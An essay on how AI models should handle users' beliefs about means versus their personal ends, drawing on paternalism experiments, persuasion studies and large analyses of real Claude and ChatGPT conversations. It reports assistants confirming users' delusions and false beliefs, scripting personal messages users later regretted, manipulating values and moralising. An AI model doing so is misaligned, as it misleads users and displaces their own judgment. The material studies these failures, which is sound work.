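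They removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 45% removed options in a way that always imposed a minimum of patience, and 38% never removed anything. Most of those who restricted the strangers thought they were helping. For every extra euro that an impatient option cost overall, they were 2.9 percentage points more likely to remove it.

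The researchers then tested what kind of mistake the menu-setters thought they were preventing. Many economists worry about present bias, the pull of an immediate reward. If the menu-setters shared this worry, they should have intervened less when every payment was at least a week away, but they imposed slightly more patience. Those who had chosen patiently for themselves a few days earlier imposed the most patience, so the menu-setters were not protecting strangers from temptations they gave in to themselves. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the menu-setters were trying to bring others into line with their own ideals.

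The menu-setters gave the strangers' own views some weight, imposing more patience on people who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on people who were content to be impatient. But they overestimated how many strangers would choose as they did, so their restrictions were poorly targeted even by their own standards. The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory game, where lighter drinkers were keener on higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

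The strangers could see exactly what each option would pay, so they had no false belief about means to correct. The menu-setters disagreed with how the strangers weighed money now against money later, and treated that preference as a problem to fix. The sums were small, and the experiment involved removing options, not conversation. Still, the menu-setters also gave advice in line with their restrictions, such as "Patience is a virtue". People who write instructions for an assistant, or rate its answers, may make the same mistake without noticing. One check would be to ask which fact the user has got wrong, because if there isn't one, the assistant is probably disputing an end.

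Even advice to take more time can depend on the adviser's own preferences. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people set rules for others who had to make a risky choice. Some required a waiting period, expecting that it would lead the average person to take less risk and so come closer to what they considered ideal. An assistant does something similar if it suggests sleeping on a decision only when it dislikes the decision.

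### A more persuasive adviser

When Mill called persuasion harmless, he was thinking of neighbours and passers-by, who are not especially persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more.

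Hackenburg and colleagues note in their work on charitable giving that earlier research had found concrete facts about what a donation achieves to be effective at moving people to act. These are facts about means, so an assistant that limits itself to them does not give up much of its influence.

An assistant could also slip its opinions into unrelated help without telling the user it was trying to change their mind. Being open about the attempt removes the deception, but it doesn't give the user more time to think or more skill at answering back.

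Cholbi thinks open argument usually respects people because it leaves the judgment to them. That is harder to assume when one side argues much better than the other. Tsai's worry about crowding out a person's own thinking is therefore more serious for an assistant than for Peter, whose daughter is used to arguing with him.

Persuasive strength matters differently for means and for ends. If an assistant talks the user on a juice fast out of a false belief about juice, its persuasiveness has helped them. If the assistant is wrong about juice, the user can still look up the evidence, ask a doctor or notice how they feel. They have no comparable way to check an argument that career should come before health, and after a persuasive enough conversation they may judge the argument by the priorities it gave them.

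## What do today's assistants do with users' ends and beliefs?

A persuasive assistant can do more damage by arguing about a user's priorities than by arguing about a means, such as juice, so it matters which kind of claim assistants dispute. The companies that build them publish relevant rules, and researchers have begun to classify large numbers of real conversations. An assistant can err by agreeing with a user's false belief about means or, in the opposite direction, by telling the user what their ends should be.

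### The companies' rules

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic treats as the final authority on how its assistant, Claude, should behave, separates a user's immediate request from the goal behind it. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concern but should then fix it their way.

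The constitution also asks Claude to volunteer information that people would want, and not to be vague about an unwelcome answer to avoid a disagreement. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. So Claude should probably tell the user planning a juice fast that it won't do much for their health, and then write the shopping list if they still want it. On divisive political questions, such as abortion, Claude should by default not share its opinion.

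The rules are less definite about personal ends. Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as what they ask for, and to accept reliance they would endorse on reflection. Like Thaler and Sunstein's latent preferences, this standard depends on what an improved version of the user would say, which Claude has to work out.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own best decisions, without steering them in pursuit of an agenda. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), an assistant that thinks a conversation is drifting away from the user's long-term goals should briefly say so, and should respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. The assistant assumes by default that those goals include learning, self-improvement and seeking the truth. This assumption is mild, but it attributes to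 users ends they may never have mentioned.

The Spec has no general rule against helping with a bad idea. Assistants should follow instructions unless a request falls into a category that calls for refusal or a more limited answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that in such cases empowering the user conflicts with preventing harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists human autonomy and a wish not to adjudicate morality among its reasons. OpenAI has been more active on beliefs. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update added examples of how to respond to people with ungrounded beliefs by acknowledging their feelings without reinforcing the ideas. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

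Neither company states a rule about ends and means, though both come close. Anthropic distinguishes a request from the goal behind it, and OpenAI distinguishes a conversation from the user's long-term goals. Both allow an assistant to question a choice for the sake of something the user already wants, but they leave the hard cases open. Under either document, an assistant may mention the cost of a second flat to the parent who is taking the faraway job, but it is unclear whether it may suggest that putting family first means being home for dinner.

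### Agreeing with a false belief

*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't true to their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them without their noticing into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

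The first two cases correspond fairly well to a false belief and a displaced end, so this study comes closest to measuring both errors in ordinary use. But a transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model screened out conversations where distortion is unlikely, such as coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly easy test on a four-level scale.

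The first three columns of figures below are approximate rates that Anthropic published with the study. The last column counts conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user reporting that they had acted on a false belief or regretted a message.

| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
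| **Reality** | Claude confirms delusions or fabricates information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Value judgment** | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| **Action** | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those about health and wellness. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the sample.

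If Claude wrote the juice-faster's shopping list without comment, the study would probably rate the conversation mild, for letting a minor error pass, or moderate, for failing to challenge a misperception. So the study captures the first error, but it doesn't show how often Claude makes that error when a user holds a false belief, because its rates are shares of all conversations and nobody counted the ones that involved a false belief. A rate of 1 in 245 would be excellent if half of all users were misinformed about something important, and poor if only 1 in 200 were.

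Sharma and colleagues also examined how the distortion came about in summaries of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Most often, Claude validated what the user already believed. The next most common pattern was false precision about things nobody could know, and Claude seldom made things up. In severe cases, it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, sometimes in capital letters. Users usually built on each confirmation, and their claims grew as the conversation went on.

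The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and many everyday beliefs about means depend on this. A user who says "I'll ignore his messages for a week so that he realises what he's lost" has an end, which is to make him realise this, and a belief that ignoring him will achieve it. The assistant has no study of this man to consult. It can easily agree, and it will rarely find out that it was wrong. The accurate correction would be that neither the user nor the assistant knows how he'll react, which is less satisfying to hear than a prediction.

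The misinformation test in *HumanAgencyBench* avoids the problem of the missing count because every message it gives an assistant contains a false claim, so each reply is a chance to correct one. Across all six of the benchmark's scales, the 20 models tested gave low to moderate support to users' agency, and results varied a good deal between developers. But a language model wrote the messages, and another graded the replies. A person who has already bought ten days' worth of juice may be harder to correct than a simulated one, and these single exchanges can't show whether an assistant gives way when the user argues back.

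### Ruling on ends

Evidence on the second error is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering them even when the intent is good. But in the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer.

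Their rating scale partly explains this pattern. A higher rating for reality distortion depends mainly on what Claude does, such as confirming a delusion, while a higher rating for value judgments depends mainly on what the user does, such as regularly seeking moral guidance. If Claude told a user once, unasked, that career ought to come before health, the conversation might get at most a mild rating, even though defenders of deference worry about exactly this intrusion.

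The category also includes many judgments that aren't about ends. The most common mechanism was judging character. In conversations about relationships, Claude called users' partners manipulative, toxic or narcissistic. These words both describe and condemn what the partner did, but they aren't claims about what the user should care about. Anthropic's summary of the study gives a clearer example of a judgment about ends, in which Claude tells someone that they should put self-protection before communication. This ranks two things the user may care about, but the rates don't show how often it happened.

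Asking for a verdict isn't wrong in itself. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may defer to others without being disempowered, as children do to their parents. If users have the right to decide, they may surely ask someone else's opinion first. But on Moran's account of commitment, a user who asks whether her marriage matters more than her career, and adopts the answer without considering the question, hasn't yet made up her mind about it. She may do so later, when she has to live by the answer.

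Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in the December sample in which a distorted value judgment had demonstrably taken hold. They warn that such cases may still have occurred, since they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user whose priorities an assistant has changed may also judge the change by the new priorities, and so see no harm to report.

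Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* looked at a broader range of conversations, about 300,000 from early 2025, and classified how Claude responded to the values users expressed. Claude strongly supported those values in 28.2% of conversations. It "reframed" them in 6.6%, acknowledging them while adding other perspectives, most often when people wanted psychological or interpersonal advice. It strongly resisted them in 3.0%, typically when people asked for something unethical.

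These figures are weak evidence that Claude mostly leaves people's ends alone. Resisting a request to deceive a customer protects the customer, and hardly bears on whether Claude respects the user's own ends. Reframing is more relevant but more ambiguous. Claude might tell the juice-faster that health matters but a different diet would serve it better, or that health matters but so does enjoying one's food. The first reply disputes a means and the second brings in another end, yet the study's "reframing" label would cover both.

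*HumanAgencyBench* tested directly for value manipulation. Models from Anthropic, the company with the most detailed rules on the subject, supported users' agency best overall but came last on avoiding value manipulation. The companies have since replaced the models it tested, so this is not a ranking of current assistants. The result still suggests that a single score for "respecting the user" would hide one of the two errors.

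Action distortion doesn't fit neatly into either type of error. Among 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it, the most common pattern was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote exactly what to send to a lover, a relative or an employer. In around 50 conversations with signs of actual harm, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached and then regretted them, with one reaction being "It wasn't me". These users may have known what they wanted and had a reasonable idea of how to get it. But for some purposes, using one's own words is part of the end itself. An apology is valuable partly because the person apologising found something to say, and a better-written one from Claude may lack that value.

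### Asking an assistant to decide

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' messages by the role in which they put the assistant. For each of four tasks, it distinguishes an "oracle" role, in which the assistant supplies the judgment, from a role in which the assistant helps the user reach their own.

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding oneself or others** | Interpreter: says what a text message means | Contextualizer: offers several possible readings |
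| **Judging right and wrong** | Evaluator: says whether a boundary was unreasonable | Deliberator: sets out what different people might think of it |
| **Choosing what to do** | Decision-maker: picks the user's fitness goals | Strategist: suggests ways to identify them |
| **Writing** | Ghost-writer: composes the message | Editor: improves the user's draft |

They applied this scheme to about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace contains prompts that 1,058 people sent to newer models in 2026. A language model sorted the prompts, and its labels agreed substantially with those of two human experts. Many of the prompts were about coding, facts or fiction, and only 18% of those from WildChat and 38% from ThoughtTrace fitted any of the eight roles.

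Among the prompts that did fit, users treated the assistant as an oracle more than 90% of the time when they wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, but only about 45% of the time when choosing what to do. People seem much readier to ask for a range of options than for a range of interpretations, such as different ways to read a text.

In the WildChat data, the shares of Interpreter and Evaluator prompts rose over the period and the share of Strategist prompts fell. Both increases were barely statistically significant, and when Cheng and colleagues counted all prompts instead of just personal ones, only the rise in Interpreter prompts held up.

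The second source is smaller but more revealing. Cheng and colleagues built a tool that labels a person's exported chat history and shares only the labels, not the conversations. They recruited people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, and 52 donated labels for 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The oracle share of their personal questions rose steadily over that period (its correlation with time was 0.80). Interpreter and Decision-maker prompts grew most clearly, and Strategist prompts declined again.

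The donors had a poor idea of how they used AI. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the ways they used it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group they ranked Decision-maker fourth, although it came first in their data, and Deliberator second, although it came second from last. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 thought the amount was about right and 4 wanted to use it more.

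This makes it harder for an assistant to rely on a user's account of how they want to be treated. A person may sincerely say that they use AI to think things through when they mostly ask it what to do. Cassam's warning about substantial self-knowledge seems to apply, since the donors were wrong about their own habits in a way that flattered them. Some may simply have misjudged how often they did something, as people also do with social media. And 52 paid volunteers, chosen because they already talked to assistants about personal matters, can't represent users in general.

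Cheng and colleagues measured how people ask, not what they do with the answers. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may realize on reading the reply that they want the opposite, and do that instead. The typology also doesn't separate ends from means. Asking what one's fitness goals should be asks the assistant for an end, while asking for a plan for the evening mostly asks it for means, yet both count as Decision-maker prompts. So the rise in these prompts doesn't show whether people are increasingly handing over their ends.

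Sharma and colleagues also found an increase in moderate or severe potential for distortion across more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate rose within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a shift towards those subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but developed over several months instead of all at once. Users may have become more trusting, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Cheng and colleagues likewise can't fully separate changes in people from changes in the models they were using.

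### Agreement and contradiction

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. They had 520 people discuss a real work or relationship decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others believed they were paired with another participant, who was in fact a language model playing a human. About 20% of messages to the AI treated it as an oracle, against 11% of messages to the supposed human. Because the two partners also wrote differently, some of the gap may come from their replies rather than from what people expect of AI.

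A second analysis addresses the two errors more directly. It used 95,405 messages from 1,015 people whom an earlier study had randomly assigned to one of three chatbots for three weeks. One chatbot affirmed its users, one contradicted them and a balanced one did neither. People treated the affirming chatbot (5.4% of messages) and the contradicting one (5.5%) as oracles slightly more often than the balanced one (4.4%). Contradiction therefore didn't reduce deference, though one might expect it to, since it reminds people that the assistant's view is only one view.

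Users of the affirming chatbot increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and other people, while users of the contradicting chatbot increasingly asked it for verdicts on right and wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the contradicting chatbot had been moralising. The differences are about one message in a hundred, and the researchers instructed the chatbots to behave as they did, so the result may not carry over to assistants that differ in subtler ways. But it is a reason not to treat more disagreement as the remedy for too much agreement. An assistant that objects to everything, without distinguishing users' beliefs about means from their priorities, may persuade them to bring it questions about priorities.

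Models also make assumptions about what a user wants from the conversation. Cheng and colleagues had several models decide, before answering a personal question, whether the user wanted to work the matter out, learn something lasting or get a fast answer. All the questions had already drawn an oracle-like reply from some assistant. Three commercial models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, assumed that the user wanted a fast answer 49% to 58% of the time, while four small open models did so at most 8% of the time. Whether someone wants an answer or wants to think the matter through is one of their ends, and their message often doesn't make it clear.

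Users' ratings do little to discourage this. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Where there were signs of actual harm, the share was below average for value judgments and actions. It was still above average for reality distortion, even though these users had acted on a false belief that the conversation had confirmed.

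Users gave low ratings when an assistant had distorted their values or actions, but this is weak evidence that people can tell when an assistant has led them away from their own values. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. The ratings therefore give little support to the argument from first-person authority. The finding that people can't tell when an assistant has misled them about the facts still stands, and it is to be expected, because someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain about it.

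Companies train preference models, which score possible replies during an assistant's training, partly on ratings like these. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to prompt Claude to confirm a doubtful claim or make a decision for the user. They drew up to 32 replies to each and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected replies were neither much more nor much less disempowering when there were more to choose from. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It did not favour disempowering replies, as users apparently did, but it did little to steer Claude away from them either.

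## How can an assistant question the means and leave the end to the user?

Users tend to give higher ratings to an assistant that confirms their false beliefs. Training on those ratings is therefore unlikely to teach it when to correct a belief and when to leave a priority alone, so designers have to build in that distinction. Existing proposals differ mainly in how the adviser determines a person's ends and what it does when those ends are unclear.

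### Choice engines

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) proposes "choice engines", which work much like Sunstein's GPS device. People tell the engine something about themselves and what they want, and it recommends one or more options. A buyer might ask for a laptop under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge. Sunstein wants AI to personalise such advice because measures that treat everyone alike often affect the wrong people. For example, calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it, and some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use.

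The engine gets the user's ends mostly from what the user reports. A car buyer would describe their habits, preferences and values, then receive a list marked "Good, Better, Best", or a single car marked "Best For You". If the buyer hasn't said enough, the engine can go by what similar people choose. Sunstein admits that an engine relying on a few cues, such as age and income, might misjudge a buyer's tastes.

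Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that personalised engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity, since people care about different things. He wants people to keep a lot of freedom to choose, though an engine can make some choices harder than others. A moderately paternalistic engine might ask "are you sure you want to?" or require extra clicks before an employee can pick a pension plan with high fees.

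This becomes harder to defend when the engine corrects biases as well as facts. Sunstein imagines a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. One buyer may pick the cheaper car without knowing about the saving, and the engine can supply that information. Another may know about it and care much more about this year than about the next ten. Sunstein would probably call that present bias and have the engine correct for it. He acknowledges that this rests on a philosophical judgement that people should count their well-being over their whole lives, much like the judgement he makes about the smoker. He may be right, but the second buyer did not ask the engine to serve that end.

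In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord objects to choice engines, which steer people towards what they would choose with enough information and no biases. He argues that the engine decides what counts as a bias, so what a user "really wants" becomes the engine's construction. In his account, each round of advice shapes what she wants next, until she agrees with the engine because she has come to resemble its model of her. McCord calls this "constitutional drift", and says that to the user it feels like becoming more rational.

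He also argues, following Mill, that judgement weakens without use. A woman who lets an engine choose one car loses very little, but if she does the same with every important decision for ten years, she may no longer be able to decide alone. She could still opt out, but without that judgement, opting out would be worth little. He cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) of high-school students who practised with ChatGPT. The students' practice scores were 48% higher, but they did 17% worse on exams without it.

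The best reply to the worry about drift is to stop engines from defining biases at all. An engine can do most of what Sunstein wants without that power. It can give the car buyer both figures and rank the cars twice, once for someone who counts the future savings in full and once for someone who mostly cares about this year's budget. Sunstein suggests something similar for pollution, where buyers could see the rankings with and without the harm to other people. The buyer then sees that there is a choice of standard and has to make it. Sunstein also suggests asking people whether they want a simple or a detailed engine, but this helps less because he would allow a default based on what AI predicts they would choose if they were informed and unbiased, which brings back the standard McCord objects to.

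The worry about disuse is harder to answer. People already rely on mechanics and dietitians without forgetting what they want from a car or a diet, and someone who spends less time comparing fuel figures may spend more time thinking about what the car is for. The exam result concerns schoolwork and doesn't show that people forget how to weigh their priorities. But McCord is right that an opt-out does little for someone who has stopped thinking about when to use it. Volunteers misjudged how often they asked ChatGPT or Claude to decide for them, which suggests that people may not notice the habit forming.

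### Accepting principles or questioning them

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, imagine software for people who know what they care about but lack the time or information to act on it. For example, a shopper who cares about animals can't investigate in the supermarket which eggs are genuinely free range. The shopper would enter their principles, and the software would gather the facts and give advice that amounts to "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this".

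This conditional form suits the view that people have authority over their ends but not their means. The advice can be correct even if the principle is unusual, and a user who dislikes the advice can either check the facts or reconsider the principle. The software does not evaluate the principle itself.

For the many people who have no explicit principles to enter, the software would ask what they consider right in various situations and work out rules from their answers, or offer a list of criteria such as animal welfare and fair trade. They could also choose a version that experts had set up in advance, such as a Catholic one. Giubilini and Savulescu would add some basic moral filters, so that the software never advised killing or stealing.

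They expect some of the advice to be unwelcome and see this as a strength. Someone who enters utilitarian principles might be told to give most of their income to charity. They could accept this, settle for giving a third, or decide that they aren't a utilitarian. As with the correction test, their response helps show what they care about, although here they may also be working it out for the first time.

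Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object to software that treats the user's values as a "fixed benchmark" because it leaves the user with little to do except accept or reject the result. If the software stopped working, its users might decide hardly better than they did before using it. The assistant they propose would start with no list of values. It would question the user's first answer, asking, for example, why they think so, what they mean by a word, whether they know that a claim has no scientific basis, or whether they have noticed that two of their statements conflict. The user would have the final word.

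When asked about the parent's distant job, a Socratic assistant could question both how much money is involved and what the parent means by putting family "first". But some of its questions challenge the user's ends while sounding neutral. For example, "Do you know that this is not a common value?" implies that being unusual is a reason to doubt a value. Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to prompt people for one criterion that makes their moral judgements coherent. Many people may not have one, just as the Dutch students' goals supported each other without a single overarching goal.

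Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, says that AI should improve people's capacity to decide for themselves instead of influencing their behaviour directly. That is a good aim, but the proposal in Lara and Deckers (2019) fits it poorly. They expect people to trust a machine's reasoning more than another person's, and suggest giving it a "personality" like the user's to increase that trust. Given the experiments in which AI out-persuaded professional canvassers, that added trust looks more like a danger than an advantage. An assistant can change someone's ends by asking skilful leading questions, without stating an opinion.

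### Four kinds of doctor

Medical ethicists had this argument decades earlier. Emanuel and Emanuel describe a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), and they write out what four kinds of doctor might say to her.

The paternalistic doctor tells a woman with breast cancer that her best option is to have the lump removed, followed by radiation. He has already asked a radiation specialist to see her, and he urges chemotherapy as well. The informative doctor gives her the figures, such as a ten-year survival rate of about 80% whether she has the whole breast removed or only the lump, followed by radiation. He also mentions a clinical trial and offers more information if she wants it.

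The interpretive doctor gives her much the same information but also talks to her about what she wants. The doctor then suggests that she wants to fight the cancer while keeping a healthy self-image and time outside hospital, which fits radiation but not months of chemotherapy, and asks, "Do I understand you?" The deliberative doctor goes further and recommends joining the trial, partly because it would help women who get the disease in future. That gives her a reason to take up an end she hadn't mentioned.

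The informative doctor's approach is the clearest version of deferring to the patient on ends but not on means. It works only if the patient's values are already "well defined and known" and she lacks only facts. Emanuel and Emanuel think this is often false, because people can be unsure what they want and can change their minds on reflection. The interpretive doctor doesn't need the patient to arrive with settled ends. According to the Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship*, this doctor doesn't judge the patient's values or rank them for her. But the doctor in the example does propose a ranking, so much depends on the closing question and on whether the patient feels able to say no. Emanuel and Emanuel warn that a doctor with little time or skill may present their own values as the patient's, and that a patient overwhelmed by illness may accept them.

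They prefer the deliberative doctor, who tries to persuade patients to adopt better health-related values. This approach seems harder to justify for an AI assistant. They imagine a doctor who knows the patient and discusses only health, and patients can switch to a doctor with different values. One assistant may talk to millions of people about any subject, and most of them know little about the values that guide it.

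Emanuel and Emanuel accept that different situations call for different models. They allow the informative approach for a single visit to a walk-in centre, where the doctor has no chance to learn the patient's values. They suggest the interpretive approach when someone's values are clear but conflict. One example is a 65-year-old woman who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned, and then relapsed a few months before the birth of her first grandchild. A user's first message to an assistant is most like the walk-in visit, so it makes sense for the assistant to begin by informing, and to start interpreting only when the user's replies show that their ends are vague or conflicting.

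### What does "healthy living" mean to this person?

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that designers need better ways of describing values before AI systems can understand users' ends. A ranking of preferences can record that someone puts health above career, but not that they want to be healthy to be there for their children. A sentence in ordinary language can record that reason, but leaves open what "health" covers. In their example, a user expresses interest in "healthy living", and the assistant asks which aspects matter. The user may care about vitality and enjoying physical activity, not about the best possible test results. The same question would help the juice-faster, because evidence that a fast lowers some measurement would mean little to a person who wants to feel energetic.

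Edelman and colleagues doubt that asking follow-up questions is enough. An assistant needs some idea of what a value is to recognize an adequate answer. After a long conversation, it also becomes hard to separate what the user would have said unprompted from what the assistant suggested and the user accepted.

One proposed remedy is to describe a value as what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and to leave out anything they want only as a means, such as wealth. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this by having a language model interview Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people at first cited the Bible and wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, but on reflection they said they were attending to things like whether she could talk to trusted mentors. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the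 process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen.

That is encouraging, but an interview like this may also replace an end. For some believers, following scripture is the value itself, and "access to trusted mentors" is a milder substitute that they accepted when a model kept asking. Leaving out wealth raises a similar problem. Mill's miser wants wealth for its own sake, so someone has to decide for each person whether it is only a means. Edelman and colleagues propose formal constraints to stop AI systems from confusing means with ends, but don't spell them out. They call the approach "still mostly theoretical" and leave open how to tell real help with a moral decision from subtle manipulation.

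Each design has a point at which somebody else's end can replace the user's.

| Design | Source of the ends | If the ends are unclear | Where an outside end can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice engine** | The user's report | Goes by what similar people choose | The definition of a bias |
| **Moral advisor** | Principles the user enters | Asks about cases or offers a list | The list, or a ready-made set of principles |
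| **Socratic assistant** | The user's first answer | Keeps asking questions | Pressure to be consistent or conventional |
| **Informative doctor** | The patient | Has no method for this | The choice of facts |
| **Interpretive doctor** | Conversation with the patient | Suggests a reading and checks it | The suggested reading |
| **Value interviews** | What the person attends to when choosing | Asks which aspects matter | The decision about what is merely a means |

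### A conversation about the distant job

Suppose the parent who is moving away for a better-paid job asks an assistant to write the email accepting it. "Family comes first for me, so I'm taking the job," they write. They add that the job pays £1,400 a month more after tax, a flat near the office costs £950 a month, and a return flight home costs about £120.

The assistant could put the email in its reply, with a short note above it: "If the main reason for the move is to leave your family better off, you may want to check the figures before you send this. The flat and a flight home every other weekend will use up about £1,210 of the extra £1,400 a month, which leaves about £190."

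The note uses "if" the way the moral advisor does. It doesn't address whether the parent should put family first or what doing so requires, and the parent can easily reply that money isn't the main reason. The email is already written, so the parent doesn't have to win an argument to get it.

Suppose the parent answers, "It isn't only the money. My dad worked away for years, and that was how he looked after us." The sum now matters less, because taking the job may be part of what this parent means by putting family first. The assistant could write, "Then the £190 may not be the deciding factor. What would looking after them well mean to you over the next couple of years? What do they think of the plan?"

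Only the parent can answer the question about looking after the family well. The assistant leaves it open because listing possibilities, such as more money or being home for dinner, would invite the parent to choose one of the assistant's ideas. The parent can find out what the family thinks. If the assistant then sums up what the parent cares about, it should ask whether it has understood, as the interpretive doctor does.

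The parent may stand by the choice and say, "We've talked about it, and I'm going." The assistant should then confirm that the email is ready and not warn about the £190 again, which is roughly what the companies' published rules would have it do. It can still help with the means of carrying out the decision. For instance, it might suggest asking the new employer to contribute to the flights, which would leave more money for home.

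The parent might instead correct the assistant: "The company pays for the flights." That leaves £450 a month, and the assistant should say so as readily as it gave the lower figure. The parent usually knows such details better than the assistant does.

Or the parent might name another end, perhaps for the first time: "Honestly, I've been stuck for years and I want this job." This doesn't show that family never came first, and the £190 hardly bears on the new end. The assistant can work from that end by asking whether the role would change whatever has made them feel stuck. If they say that family still matters just as much, it can ask which should take priority if the two conflict, and accept "I don't know yet" as an answer.

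Most of these steps cost the parent something, and any of them can go wrong.

| Step | What it costs the parent | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional correction** | A few lines to read | The assistant has a figure wrong or has misread what the job is for |
| **Open question** | Thought and typing, when they only wanted an email | They make up an answer, or the question steers them to one |
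| **Help with the choice they keep** | Nothing | They never understood the sum and go ahead because of that |
| **Working from a restated end** | Almost nothing | They said it only to end the discussion |
| **Repeating the correction** | Irritation, and less patience with the next warning | They give in without agreeing |

The open question is probably most burdensome in ordinary use. Most people who ask for an email just want the email, and an assistant that examined everyone's values before helping would be very irritating. It makes sense to ask only when the answer would change what the assistant says next. In this conversation, the assistant didn't ask until the parent had said that the money wasn't the whole reason.

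### How hard to press

A correction is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that hearing the fact would lead the user to a choice they would prefer, *L* is the loss they would avoid, and *c* is the burden of raising it, including the annoyance.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the parent hasn't done the sum and would turn down the job on seeing it. A mistake might cost £3,000 if their present employer would take them back after three months, or £20,000 if they would have to give up their post for good. The note is worth about £300 in the first case and £2,000 in the second, far more than the trouble of reading it. Once the parent has said they have done the sum and are going anyway, the chance that a reminder would help might fall to one in five hundred. A second note is then worth about £6 or £40, and the parent may well stop listening to the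 assistant.

These numbers are invented, but they show why high stakes justify correcting the user more clearly than they justify repeating the correction. If a choice is hard to undo, the assistant should state the fact plainly before the user acts, and perhaps check that the user has understood it. The higher stakes give it no more reason to argue about the user's priorities. The calculation also counts only the user's welfare, not their right to decide, so even a large *L* doesn't entitle the assistant to hold back the email for the parent's own good.

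The assistant could also suggest ways to keep the decision reversible, such as asking the present employer for six months' unpaid leave, or renting a room by the month before signing a lease on a flat. This advice is useful whether the parent cares most about money, providing or getting unstuck, so the assistant can give it without knowing which. It also gives the parent time to find out how the arrangement feels, which may be the only way for someone with unsettled ends to learn whether it was a good choice.

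Emanuel and Emanuel accept paternalism in emergencies, when waiting for consent might cause irreversible harm. An assistant rarely faces anything so urgent, but some cases come close. If the juice-faster mentions that they take insulin and are starting today, the assistant should warn of low blood sugar in its first sentence and urge them to speak to their doctor or pharmacist before they start. Questions about what health means to them would only delay the warning. If the assistant declines to write the plan until they have had that conversation, it should say why, so that the user can respond.
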